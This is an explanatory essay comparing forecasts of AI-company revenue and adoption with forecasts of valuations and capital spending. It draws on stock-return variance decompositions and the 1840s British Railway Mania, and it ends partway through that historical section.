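# Forecasting AI revenue and adoption compared with forecasting AI valuations and investment

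## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of chips for artificial intelligence (AI), reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Three days later its shares fell 14% in one day and closed more than 47% below their October peak, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026).

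The departure of Nvidia's chief executive and investigations into the company explain part of the fall, but investors had already begun to doubt that AI demand would last. Someone who forecast the revenue perfectly in early October and bought shares because of that forecast would have lost nearly half their money.

People who plan around AI rely on two kinds of forecast. Some predict fundamentals, which can be counted in the present, such as revenue, users and installed computing power. Others predict share prices and companies' capital spending, which depend on what people expect of a more distant future. Forecasts of fundamentals seem easier to trust, but testing this requires carefully defining each quantity and how to score a forecast once the outcome is known.

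### The quantities

Revenue is the money a company earns from customers over a period. Recognised revenue, such as Nvidia's $115.8 billion, is the amount a company books for a past quarter or year under accounting rules. Young AI companies more often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue, often one month's, multiplied to give a yearly figure.

A fast-growing company's run rate can be much higher than its revenue for the year. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, put the run rate of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $6 billion in December 2024, compared with revenue of $3.7 billion for the whole year. Both figures can be right. If revenue grows steadily by a factor *g* over a year, the year's total is (1 − 1/*g*) / ln *g* of the closing run rate. For a company whose revenue triples, that is about 61%, or $3.6 billion in OpenAI's case. A judge who carelessly scored a correct forecast of the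 $6 billion run rate against the year's revenue would conclude that the forecast was more than 50% too high.

A forecast of user numbers needs to specify whether it counts people who have tried a product once, people who use it weekly or people who pay for it, because these totals are very different. Installed computing power is the capacity of the chips already in place, which analysts measure in calculations per second or in the electric power the chips draw.

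Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Companies report capex in their public accounts, as they do revenue. But like share prices, capex depends on expectations, because managers decide how much to spend based on what they expect to earn.

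In *Expectations and Investment*, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016) studied Duke University's quarterly survey of finance chiefs at US companies. When finance chiefs expected faster profit growth over the next twelve months, their companies planned more investment and then carried it out. This link held after the economists controlled for stock-market measures of the value of new investment. Past profits also predicted the finance chiefs' forecast errors, which suggests that they were extrapolating from recent profits.

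Any errors in the expectations behind the spending therefore carry over into a capex forecast. The risk is probably smaller over the next few quarters, because companies pay some time after they decide to build, and a forecaster can estimate some of the coming spending from plans they have already made.

### Valuation as revenue times a multiple

A company's valuation is the total worth that investors put on it: the share price times the number of shares. Nvidia's was $3.03 trillion at the close on 20 November. A multiple is a valuation divided by a fundamental, usually revenue or profit. Four times Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue is $463 billion, so investors were paying about 6.5 times a year's revenue at that pace. The definition can be turned round into an identity that holds for any company at any time:

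valuation = revenue × multiple

The multiple tends to rise when investors expect faster growth or more profit from each dollar of sales, and to fall when they raise the discount rate, the yearly return they require. Suppose an analyst forecasts revenue of 100 and a multiple of 20, for a valuation of 2,000. Revenue then exceeds the forecast, but investors become much less enthusiastic.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast | Log error |
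|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 130 | 1.30 | +0.26 |
| Multiple | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Valuation | 2,000 | 1,560 | 0.78 | −0.25 |

The log error is the natural logarithm of the outcome divided by the forecast. Valuation is revenue times the multiple, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log errors in revenue and the multiple add up exactly to the log error in the valuation. The analyst's revenue forecast was too low, but the valuation forecast was still too high because the forecast multiple was too high.

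Because the errors add, the variance of the valuation error across many forecasts equals the variance of the revenue error, plus the variance of the multiple error, plus twice their covariance. If the two errors are independent, the covariance is zero. If their standard deviations are then 0.2 for revenue and 0.4 for the multiple, the standard deviation of the valuation error is √(0.04 + 0.16), or about 0.45. Perfect knowledge of future revenue would reduce it only to 0.40.

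Assuming that errors in the revenue and multiple forecasts are independent is convenient but often wrong. Strong sales can persuade investors that more growth is coming, so the multiple rises along with revenue and the errors reinforce each other. But investors may have already priced in the growth, so that revenue rises while the share price stays flat, the multiple shrinks, and the errors cancel. If the multiple in the example had been 15.4, the valuation would have been 2,002, almost exactly as forecast, even though the revenue and multiple forecasts were both wrong. An accurate valuation forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood the business.

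Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, worked through a long-run example of this kind. A share trades at 100 times the coming year's expected profit, and over ten years the multiple falls to a more ordinary 20. Profit must grow fivefold, or 17.5% a year, for the price to stay the same. To give shareholders a return of 10% a year, profit must grow by 29.2% a year over the decade. In US company records from 1951 to 1998, about one in twenty surviving companies increased profit that fast.

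### A price already contains a forecast

An investor who pays 100 times profit for a share is betting on growth, so the price reflects a forecast. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) compares investing with betting on horses. The odds express the crowd's estimate of each horse's chances, and a bettor gains by finding a horse whose chances are better than its odds imply. Backing the favourite earns nothing special if the odds already reflect how good it is.

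If investors become sure that a share will be worth 20% more next month, they buy it now, and their buying raises the price until the sure gain has disappeared. After that, only surprises move the price. A surprise is usually measured against the consensus estimate, the average of the forecasts that investment analysts publish. When Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled, it also gave guidance (a company's own public forecast) of $130 billion for the following quarter. Its shares rose 2.3% in after-hours trading that evening (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang*). A rise that small is consistent with investors having already expected most of the good news.

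Nobody can compete revenue growth away by buying next year's sales at this year's level, so growth can persist and a forecaster can benefit from noticing it. Chan and colleagues tested for persistence by counting the companies whose growth beat the median five years in a row. If each year were a coin toss, 3.1% of companies would do so. For sales growth, the figure was 6.3% across all companies and 8.5% among technology companies. For profit growth, it was 3.0% across all companies, no better than chance. A company can keep sales rising by cutting prices or entering new markets, but this may reduce its profit margins.

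So the persistence seen in revenue is mostly absent from profit, which is what shareholders are ultimately buying. This helps explain why Mauboussin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between sales growth and total shareholder return among large companies: 0.20 over one year and 0.28 over five. Squaring 0.28 gives 0.08, so someone who knew every company's sales growth five years ahead could have accounted for about 8% of the variation in returns.

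### Making the comparison fair

Comparing revenue forecasts with valuation forecasts requires a common measure of error. Most businesses use the average percentage error, but *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* (Tofallis, 2015) showed that this favours methods that forecast too low. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 misses by 50% and a forecast of 200 misses by 100%, although each is wrong by a factor of two. The error is capped at 100% for low forecasts but has no limit for high ones. Tofallis recommends the logarithm of forecast divided by outcome. Dividing outcome by forecast changes only the sign, so the forecast of 50 scores +0.69, the forecast of 200 scores −0.69, and a positive error means that the outcome exceeded the forecast.

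The horizon, the length of time between a forecast and the date it is about, must also match. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that different forces govern short and long horizons, so averaging over both mixes very different tasks. If a share price moves by an independent shock each quarter, the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the number of quarters, making it about 4.5 times as large over five years as over one quarter.

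Revenue errors can build up faster than that. A forecaster who assumes that revenue will triple every year, when it actually grows 4.7-fold, has a log error of 0.45 after one year and 0.90 after two, because the same mistake recurs. Any advantage revenue forecasts have over price forecasts may well shrink as the forecast horizon lengthens. Comparing a company's revenue guidance for next quarter with a five-year share-price target would not show which quantity is easier to forecast, because the horizons differ.

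Bias is the average of a forecaster's log errors, and scatter is their spread around that average. The mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. A steady bias can be corrected, since someone who is always 0.3 too low in natural logs can multiply every forecast by 1.35, but scatter cannot be corrected this way. It is hard to tell bias from scatter using data from a single boom. If ten analysts all underestimate AI revenue in the same year, they may all be habitually too cautious, or one unforeseen event may have made all ten forecasts too low.

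Forecasters also tend to be too sure of themselves. Mauboussin and colleagues compared analysts' forecasts of three-year sales growth at about 1,000 large companies with actual growth since 1950. They found that the forecasts had a standard deviation of 8.3%, against 18.7% for actual growth. They read this as overconfidence, but even ideal forecasts vary less than outcomes because they leave out everything that nobody could have foreseen. A survey they cite is better evidence. Finance chiefs gave ranges for the stock market's return that they were 80% sure of, and the return fell inside the range only a third of the time.

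A small error doesn't prove skill, because some quantities barely move. Skill means beating a naive forecast, a simple rule that anybody could apply. For share prices, the naive forecast is that the price won't change. If prices follow a random walk, in which each change is pure chance, today's price is the best possible forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues count stock-market data among the series that come close to a random walk. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), today's price has beaten the great majority of professional forecasters.

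For AI revenue, a baseline of "no change" is far too easy to beat, so a harder test is to assume that growth continues at its previous rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, applied this baseline to OpenAI in 2025. The company's revenue run rate had been growing 3.2-fold a year and stood at $13 billion in August. At that pace, it would pass $20 billion by the end of December.

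Another naive forecast uses a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a large set of comparable past cases. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) applies this method to OpenAI's projection of $145 billion in revenue in 2029, which implies growth of 108% a year from 2024. It uses 18,897 five-year records of US public companies that began with sales of $2–5 billion. Their sales grew by an average of 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6%, and none grew as fast as OpenAI projected. Two reasonable naive rules can therefore give very different forecasts for the same company, so a forecaster's apparent skill depends a good deal on which rule is used as the benchmark.

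A quantity that is easy to measure can still be hard to forecast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The figures are rough, and the two companies book sales through cloud partners differently, but nobody doubts the direction or approximate size of the change. A forecast of no change would have had a log error of 1.25. A forecast that growth would continue at its 2025 rate of 4.7-fold a year would have predicted just under $80 billion, a log error of about 0.3. The second forecast is much better, but the actual figure was still about a third higher after less than eight months.

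## What moves share prices: splitting the variance of US stock returns

A multiple can fall because investors expect less cash in later years or because they raise the discount rate. Anyone who forecasts valuations needs to know which matters more. Economists have studied this question for more than four decades, mostly using data on the whole US stock market, and they still disagree.

### Prices and the dividends that followed

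In theory, a share is worth the cash it will pay its owner, with each payment discounted for the wait. For large US companies, most of that cash comes as dividends. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, tested the theory with hindsight. He took the dividends that companies in the Standard and Poor's index paid from 1871 to 1979, removed inflation and the long-run growth trend, and discounted them at a constant rate. This gave the price that an investor with perfect foresight would have paid in each year. He had to assume a value for dividends after 1979, but this hardly affects the early years.

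If actual prices were the best possible forecasts of these perfect-foresight prices, they should vary less than their target. The error in a best forecast is unrelated to the forecast itself, because otherwise a forecaster could use the relation to improve it. The variances therefore add up:

variance of perfect-foresight price = variance of actual price + variance of forecast error

A variance can't be negative, so the actual price should vary no more than the perfect-foresight price. In the data, the standard deviation of the actual price was 50.1, compared with 9.0 for the perfect-foresight price. For the 30 companies in the 1928 Dow Jones index, which Shiller followed to 1979, the standard deviations were 356 and 27. Economists call this gap excess volatility.

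Even the Great Depression had little effect on the perfect-foresight price, which is a sum over many decades of dividends. Dividends on the Standard and Poor's shares fell well below trend, by 10% to 25%, in only four years of the 1930s.

The test's obvious weak point is its assumption of a constant discount rate. Shiller calculated how much the rate would have to vary for the theory to hold, and found a standard deviation of at least 4.4 percentage points. The rate would then normally range from about −4% to 13.5% a year after inflation, which he thought far too wide. He also conceded that investors might have feared disasters that never came, though nobody can check this statistically. Forty years later, *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So* (Anghel and Caraiani, 2021) reappraised the test and found that the excess movement remained but was smaller.

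### An identity for the price-dividend ratio

Shiller's test leaves open how much of the movement comes from expected dividends and how much from required returns. In 1988 he and John Campbell published an approximation that economists have used ever since to divide it up. De la O and Myers (2021), in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, set out the steps, starting from the definition of a one-year return. An investor pays the price P today and a year later has the new price plus a dividend D:

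1 + return = (Pₜ₊₁ + Dₜ₊₁) / Pₜ

Dividing prices by dividends turns this into an equation about the price-dividend ratio and dividend growth:

1 + return = (Pₜ₊₁/Dₜ₊₁ + 1) × (Dₜ₊₁/Dₜ) ÷ (Pₜ/Dₜ)

Now take logarithms. Let r be the log return, Δd the log growth of dividends and pd the log of the price-dividend ratio. The only awkward term is the logarithm of the ratio plus one, which a straight line fits well as long as the ratio stays near its average. The slope of that line is ρ, the average ratio divided by the average ratio plus one. If shares trade at 24 times dividends on average, ρ is 24/25, or 0.96. Rearranged, the equation becomes:

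pdₜ ≈ constant + Δdₜ₊₁ − rₜ₊₁ + ρ pdₜ₊₁

The same equation holds for next year's ratio, the one after that, and so on. Substituting each into the one before gives the Campbell–Shiller identity:

pdₜ ≈ constant + (Δdₜ₊₁ + ρΔdₜ₊₂ + ρ²Δdₜ₊₃ + …) − (rₜ₊₁ + ρrₜ₊₂ + ρ²rₜ₊₃ + …)

The last step assumes that investors don't expect the ratio to grow explosively for ever. Given that assumption and the straight-line approximation, the equation follows from the definition of a return. If shares are expensive relative to dividends today, either dividends will grow faster or later returns will be lower. The equation also holds for what investors expect, even if their expectations are foolish, as long as those expectations are consistent with one another.

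In 1991 Campbell applied the same arithmetic to surprises. When a return differs from what investors expected, they must have revised their expectations of dividends, of later returns, or of both:

unexpected return ≈ cash-flow news − discount-rate news

Cash-flow news is the change in the expected discounted sum of present and future dividend growth. Discount-rate news is the change in the expected discounted sum of later returns, and it is subtracted because a higher required return lowers the price today. The variance of unexpected returns is the variance of cash-flow news plus the variance of discount-rate news, minus twice their covariance. If investors tend to require lower returns when the outlook for profits improves, the covariance is negative and the two kinds of news tend to move prices in the same direction.

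### The price of one percentage point

With ρ at 0.96, the identity shows how strongly prices respond to different changes in expectations.

| Change in expectations | Calculation | Change in log price | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts 10% higher for good | ln 1.10 | +0.095 | +10% |
| Payouts 10% lower for one year only | ln 0.90 × (1 − 0.96) | −0.004 | −0.4% |
| Growth one point higher for good | 0.01 / (1 − 0.96) | +0.25 | +28% |
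| Discount rate one point higher for good | −0.01 / (1 − 0.96) | −0.25 | −22% |
| Discount rate one point higher, then fading | −0.01 / (1 − 0.96 × 0.9) | −0.07 | −7% |

In the last row, the rise has a persistence of 0.9, so 90% of it remains after one year and 81% after two. A discount-rate change that fades at this speed has less than a third of the effect of a permanent one.

Losing a year of payouts barely changes a share's price, but one percentage point of lasting growth is worth more than 25% of the price. A disappointing quarter can therefore lower the price by far more than the missing cash if investors take it as evidence of slower growth for years to come.

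The effect also depends on how far in the future the payouts are. With constant growth, the price equals next year's payout divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. A gap of 4 percentage points gives a price of 25 times the payout. If the gap widens to 5 points, the price falls by a fifth, close to the approximation in the table. But a fast-growing company with a gap of 2 points trades at 50 times its payout, and the same one-point increase cuts its price by a third.

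Software shares were in a similar position in 2026. Analysts usually forecast each year's profits for some years and then add a terminal value, a single figure for all later years. *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* (龙, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Ryan Hammond of Goldman Sachs estimated that terminal value made up about 85% of the software sector's present value at the start of the year. On that estimate, share prices would fall 17% if investors cut the terminal value by a fifth, but only 7.5% if they halved all the cash expected in the earlier years.

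Software companies' price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by yearly profit per share, peaked at 39 in 2025, fell to 21 in March 2026 and rose to 25 by June. Hammond linked the swings to a dispute about whether AI would help software companies or bring them cheap competitors that hold down their growth and profit margins. That dispute is about future cash, yet it showed up in the ratio, so a falling ratio does not by itself show discount-rate news. The same caution applies to Nvidia's fall in November 2026.

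### The whole market and the single company

To measure the two kinds of news, economists need to know what investors expected. The traditional method infers this from a vector autoregression, a set of regressions that predict next period's return and a few other variables from this period's values. Economists chain these predictions together to get an expected return for every later period, then use the month-to-month change in those expectations to estimate discount-rate news.

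*What Moves the Stock and Bond Markets?* (Campbell and Ammer, 1991) applied this method to monthly US data from after the Second World War. It found that news about future returns accounted for most of the variation in stock returns in excess of interest rates, and that changes in expected dividends mattered less.

Cochrane (2011), in *Discount Rates*, made the case more strongly. Using annual data from 1947 to 2009, he measured how the dividend yield, the inverse of the price-dividend ratio, predicted returns and dividend growth over the next 15 years and the yield at the end of them. Under the identity, the three contributions must add up to about one. Returns contributed 1.01, dividend growth 0.11, which he treats as statistically no different from zero, and the final yield -0.11. High prices relative to dividends had been followed by poor returns, with no noticeably faster dividend growth.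 He concluded that changing discount rates account for all of the variation in the price-dividend ratio.

These estimates come from 63 years of data, which contain only about four separate 15-year periods, and Cochrane's table gives no standard errors. He argues that estimates of one and zero are still poor grounds for believing the true values are zero and one. The dividend yield is also of limited use for timing the market, since it explained 9% of the variation in returns over one year and 28% over five.

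Discount rates account for all of the variance only when the quantity studied is the price-dividend ratio. If dividends and prices both rise by 10%, shareholders are 10% richer but the ratio hasn't moved, so a study of the ratio misses the gain. *The sources of stock market fluctuations* (Cochrane, 2015), a later essay, attributes all of the variance of the price-dividend ratio and about half of the variance of one-year returns to discount rates. Over a long enough period, it attributes all of the variation in prices to dividends, because prices cannot drift away from dividends forever.

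That period is longer than any company's planning horizon. In Cochrane's estimates, 94% of a deviation in the ratio remains after a year, so half of it remains after 11 years. Even over 50 years, he attributes only about 80% of price variance to dividends. A strategist who expects valuations to return to line with fundamentals within five years is probably expecting the correction too soon, since it has usually taken much longer.

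Cash-flow news matters more for single companies than for the market as a whole. Vuolteenaho (2002), in *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?*, also used a vector autoregression and found that, for a typical share, the variance of cash-flow news was more than twice that of discount-rate news. He also found that discount-rate news is highly correlated across companies, which reconciles this result with those for the whole market. When investors become more nervous, they mark down nearly all shares, whereas a failed product or a new customer mostly affects one company.

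Suppose that at each of 100 equally large companies, cash-flow news has a variance of 2 and discount-rate news has a variance of 1. If the cash-flow news is unrelated from one company to the next and the discount-rate news is the same for all, then in a portfolio of all 100 the cash-flow variance falls to 0.02 while the discount-rate variance stays at 1. Discount-rate news then accounts for most of the portfolio's variance, although it was the smaller part at every company. A group of AI companies probably falls between a single company and this portfolio. AI companies share customers and suppliers, so bad news about demand for AI would not average out across them.

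Required returns and profits also affect each other. In *Growth or Glamour?* (Campbell, Polk and Vuolteenaho, 2005), the cash flows of growth companies, whose shares are expensive relative to their present fundamentals, were especially sensitive to the temporary market-wide swings that come from changes in required returns. A revenue forecaster who ignores investors' mood could miss this effect, particularly for a company whose customers pay with money they raised from investors.

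### Asking investors what they expect

These estimates all infer investors' expectations from later outcomes, assuming investors were right on average. De la O and Myers dropped that assumption and used surveys. For expected dividends and profits, they added up analysts' forecasts for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and adjusted the forecasts to horizons of exactly 12 or 24 months. For expected returns, they used Duke University's survey of chief financial officers, with several other surveys as a check.

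Expected profit growth over the next year had a standard deviation of 27.5%, and expected dividend growth had one of 8.1%. The finance chiefs' expected return for the year had a standard deviation of only 1.3%, far too small to explain the movement in the price-dividend ratio, which had a standard deviation of 18%. If anything, finance chiefs expected slightly higher returns when shares were expensive, whereas a falling discount rate would imply lower returns.

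One-year forecasts of dividend growth accounted for 39% of the variation in the price-dividend ratio between 2003 and 2015. One-year forecasts of profit growth accounted for 42% of the variation in the price-earnings ratio between 1976 and 2015. Adding second-year forecasts raised both figures to about 65%. De la O and Myers had no survey data on dividends and profits for later years, so they fitted a curve that assumes changes in expectations fade over time. With these estimates included, expected dividend growth accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the price-dividend ratio, and expected profit growth accounted for at least 63% of the variation in the price-earnings ratio.

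Cochrane attributes movements in valuations to discount rates, while De la O and Myers attribute them to expected cash flows, and both can be right about the data. Suppose investors become convinced that dividends will grow one percentage point faster forever, and they bid prices up by 28%. The extra growth never comes, and prices fall back. A researcher who looks only at the historical record will see a high price followed by ordinary dividends and poor returns, and will attribute the episode to discount rates. A researcher who surveyed the investors at the time will attribute it to cash flows, because the investors expected dividends to grow faster. Cochrane says that his facts fit a story of fads and bubbles as easily as one of rational investors whose attitudes to risk change.

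If the survey reading is correct, mistaken forecasts of fundamentals cause a large part of the swings in share prices. De la O and Myers found that the errors were predictable. Expectations of growth were too high when shares were expensive relative to dividends or profits, and too low when shares were cheap. In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (2024), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from an index of analysts' long-term profit forecasts for S&P 500 companies. The index predicted later forecast errors and later returns, for the whole market and for individual shares. In their account, good news makes investors too optimistic about long-term profits, prices rise too far, and returns are poor as the profits disappoint.

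Researchers disagree about whether the important errors are in investors' short-term or long-term profit forecasts. In the companion paper *Real Cash Flow Expectations and Asset Prices*, De la O and Myers (2021) traced the main puzzles in stock and bond prices to errors about short-term profit growth and long-term inflation, and found no role for errors about long-term profit growth. Bordalo and colleagues give errors in long-term profit forecasts the main role. The dispute matters because forecasters can find and correct errors about the next year or two fairly soon, but an error about profits in ten years' time may inflate a price for much of a decade before anyone can prove it wrong.

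Analysts' forecasts may not match the beliefs of the people who set prices. In their review *Expectations Data in Asset Pricing* (2022), Adam and Nagel judge that expectations of cash flows and prices account for much of the market's volatility, but warn that measurement errors and differences of opinion among investors complicate the use of surveys. De la O and Myers reply that analysts sign their forecasts, that accuracy affects their pay and careers, and that financial firms' own trades are consistent with what their analysts write. The percentages describe which expectations moved together with prices, and De la O and Myers are clear that their split does not establish cause. An analyst who raises a profit forecast because the share price has soared would produce the same correlation.

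### How much depends on the method

The statistical split depends on which variables the model includes. Researchers who use a vector autoregression typically estimate one kind of news and attribute the rest of the unexpected return to the other. If the market unexpectedly falls by 0.20 in logs, one model might attribute 0.05 of the fall to higher required returns, leaving 0.15 for cash-flow news. Adding a variable that helps predict returns might change those figures to 0.12 and 0.08. Neither estimate uses data on investors' profit expectations. If researchers instead model dividends directly and treat discount-rate news as the remainder, whatever the model omits is attributed to discount-rate news.

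*A Matter of Principle*, a study of accounting reports, found evidence that this problem occurs in practice. The study extracts news about expected returns and news about cash flows from companies' financial statements, then tests each against later returns. News about expected returns should predict them, and cash-flow news should not. The accounting measures passed, while measures from the usual return decomposition failed tests of this kind.

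Cochrane's 15-year regressions are less exposed to the problem, because he estimated the contributions of returns, dividend growth and the final yield separately and could check that they added up to one. He also tried adding a second predictor, the ratio of consumption to wealth. Together with the dividend yield, it explained 26% of the variation in one-year returns, compared with about 10% for the yield alone over nearly the same years. Adding it barely changed how much of the variation in the price-dividend ratio he attributed to each of the three components, because it mostly shifted expected returns from distant years to nearer ones. But Cochrane did not know whether other predictors would behave the same way.

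Many of the companies that matter most in AI don't fit the original identity at all. A company that pays no dividend has no price-dividend ratio, and one that makes losses has no meaningful price-earnings ratio. Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026), in *Accounting for News*, avoid both difficulties with an exact identity that works for any fundamental, including sales:

return = growth of the fundamental + payouts − later returns + change in the ratio of price to the fundamental

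Researchers can measure every term after the event, so none is a remainder. Wang and colleagues applied the identity to 466,000 reports that US companies filed with the stock-market regulator between 2014 and 2023 to announce important events. They used a language model trained only on text from before 2014 to convert each report into numbers, and from these they estimated that the text could account for 5.5% of the variance in that day's share-price moves. The part explained by the text accounted for 28% of the relation between the day's returns and sales growth over the following year.

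A share price on the day of an announcement therefore moves mostly for reasons that this reading of the document cannot capture, and the part it does capture is much more closely related to later sales. If the ratio of price to sales has risen by the end of the period, investors may expect faster growth after that date or may have become willing to accept a lower return. The accounting identity cannot separate these two explanations.

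The split may also change from year to year, so an average over sixty years may be a poor guide to what drove prices in any particular few months. Sun (2026), in *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy*, studied how the US stock market responds when the central bank surprises investors. An interest-rate cut shifts wealth between households. In periods when much of that wealth went to people who readily put extra money into risky assets, share prices rose partly because investors came to require lower returns. When little of it went to them, this effect disappeared.

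### Does this make revenue easy to forecast?

Revenue can be hard to forecast even if discount rates account for most of the variance in whole-market returns, because a share of variance is a ratio and doesn't measure the absolute size of an error. Suppose cash-flow news makes up a quarter of the variance of unexpected returns and is unrelated to discount-rate news. If the returns have a standard deviation of 20%, cash-flow news has a standard deviation of 10%. For a volatile technology share with a standard deviation of 60%, the same quarter implies a standard deviation of 30% for cash-flow news.

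Cash-flow news is, by definition, the part of future payouts that investors had failed to foresee. Vuolteenaho's result means that these surprises are large for a typical company, which is evidence against the view that a company's distant profits are easy to predict. The surprises can be large even when investors forecast next quarter's revenue well, since a small surprise now may change expectations for many years. Dividends also depend on more than revenue, because companies smooth them and because costs, competition and new investment affect how much is left to pay out.

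De la O and Myers also compared forecasts with outcomes, which gives better evidence. The correlation between analysts' one-year forecasts and actual growth was 0.74 for dividends and 0.48 for profits. For finance chiefs' forecasts of stock-market returns, the correlation with actual returns was −0.03. The analysts' dividend forecasts had a correlation of only 0.29 with growth over the previous year, so the analysts were not merely extending the latest trend.

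So for large US companies as a group, one-year forecasts of fundamentals contained information, while one-year forecasts of returns contained almost none. The comparison is not quite fair, because different people made the two kinds of forecast and the dividend figures cover only 2003 to 2015. Correlation also does not measure bias. The profit forecasts did reasonably well in normal times and recoveries but usually missed the busts, and their correlation with outcomes was only 0.33 for 1976 to 2002.

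The bias was worst when shares were expensive. A planner who uses analysts' profit forecasts as a more cautious alternative to share prices during a boom is therefore likely to adopt some of the same optimism, and the forecasts and prices may both turn out too high in the same year.

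## Two earlier booms: British railways in the 1840s and the internet in the 1990s

In the British Railway Mania of the 1840s, revenue forecasts and share prices were too high in the same years. At the peak in 1847, investors spent £43.9 million on building railways, about 7% of the country's yearly output and more than twice its military spending. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

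Two researchers have reconstructed the episode and disagree about what went wrong. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors shared a delusion about revenue which simple arithmetic could have dispelled. Gareth Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, argues that they priced railway shares sensibly, given that they could see only a year or two ahead. (He is a different economist from the John Campbell of the Campbell–Shiller identity.) Their figures show how far apart the peaks were:

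| Series | Peak | Level at the peak | Later level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices of established railways (January 1843 = 1,000) | August 1845 | 1,717 | 734 at the end of 1850 |
| New line approved by Parliament | 1846 | 4,538 miles | 8 miles in 1850 |
| Spending on construction | 1847 | £43.9 million | £13.1 million in 1850 |
| Dividends, as a share of the capital paid in | July 1847 | 7.3% | 2.9% at the end of 1850 |
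| Railway revenue | None: it rose every year | £6.1 million in 1845 | £12.7 million in 1850 |

Revenue doubled over the same five years that share prices fell by 57%. Some shareholders did much worse than the index. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her shares in the York and North Midland Railway, first sold at £50, had once reached £120 and had since fallen to £20.

### Why construction peaked two years after prices

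A company that wanted to build a line had to deposit its plans by 30 November, and Parliament examined them in the following year's session. Construction usually began about a year after approval and took several years. Companies submitted about 800 schemes in the rush of autumn 1845, so Parliament approved the most mileage in 1846, when share prices were already well below their peak.

Investors also paid for new shares in instalments. They put down a small deposit and owed the rest whenever the company called for it, so someone who subscribed in 1845 was committed to paying in 1846 and 1847. In 1850 shareholders spent as much as they had in 1845, though few wanted to spend more. They had already spent so much on half-built lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than getting nothing.

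The fall in share prices in late 1845 was a poor guide to railway construction for the next two years, during which yearly spending more than tripled. The mileage Parliament had approved was a better guide to the direction of spending, though it overstated the amount. Parliament approved nearly 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848, but the network grew by only about 5,300 miles from the end of 1843 to the end of 1852.

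### How promoters estimated revenue

Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, and to get it they had to show that people would use the line. They hired specialists called traffic takers to supply the evidence. Odlyzko traces the traffic takers' method to hearings on the London and Birmingham Railway in 1832. Observers stood at points along the existing roads, day and night, usually for two weeks, and counted the coaches. The traffic taker assumed ten passengers for each four-horse coach and eight for each two-horse coach, doubled the total, and multiplied it by the distance and the expected fare, usually two old pence a mile. He then added the expected revenue from goods that already travelled by road in the same direction, using railway prices and assuming no growth.

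Suppose observers counted 20 four-horse coaches a day on a 50-mile road. That makes 200 passengers, or 400 after doubling. Each would pay 100 pence (at 240 pence to the pound), so the line could expect about £167 a day from passengers, or £61,000 a year.

The assumption that a new railway would at least double traffic was largely a guess. When the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, it raised the number of travellers between the two cities from about 450 a day to between 1,050 and 1,200. The London and Birmingham's promoters assumed that their line would also at least double traffic, Parliament approved the line, and the assumption became standard practice.

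Railway revenue forecasts were surprisingly accurate in the 1830s. Odlyzko compares estimates made in 1836 for six lines with their results in 1843. Total revenue was 80% of the estimate, and individual lines ranged from 60% to 106%. Revenue kept growing, and he calculates that by 1845 the estimates were within 5% or 10% of the results. The cost forecasts were far worse. The six lines cost £11.6 million to build instead of the estimated £5.7 million, so in 1843 they earned 4.5% on their capital instead of the promised 10.3%.

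The revenue estimates were good partly because large errors cancelled out. In the first half of 1843, the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50% more passengers than forecast, but the average journey was 20% shorter and the average fare per mile 35% lower. Multiplying the three ratios (1.50 × 0.80 × 0.65) gives passenger revenue of about 78% of the forecast. By 1844–45 the line's total revenue was only 7% below forecast.

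Railway promoters talked about passengers but seldom about fares. A common claim in the 1840s was that "traffic has exceeded the most sanguine expectations", and for passenger numbers this was true. A pamphlet by the secretary of one railway showed that 13 established lines had carried 2.3 times as many passengers as estimated. Investors concluded that the traffic takers who made such estimates were habitually too cautious, and wrongly treated their revenue estimates as a minimum.

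### The revenue forecasts of the Mania

For the lines approved in 1845, promoters planned to raise £40.9 million and forecast revenue of £4.67 million a year, or 11.4% of the capital. After working expenses, this would leave a return of 7%. Odlyzko applies the 11.4% ratio to the 4,000 miles of new line open by 1850, at the planned cost of £20,000 a mile, which gives an expected revenue of £9.1 million a year. He estimates that those lines actually brought in £6 million at most.

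Revenue was only part of the problem. By his estimates, revenue on the new lines was 30% to 40% below forecast, working expenses took about 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and construction cost about 50% more than planned. Taking the middle of the range for revenue, the return on each £100 of planned capital works out as follows:

planned return = 11.4 × 0.60 = 6.8%

actual return = 11.4 × 0.65 × 0.50 ÷ 1.5 = 2.5%

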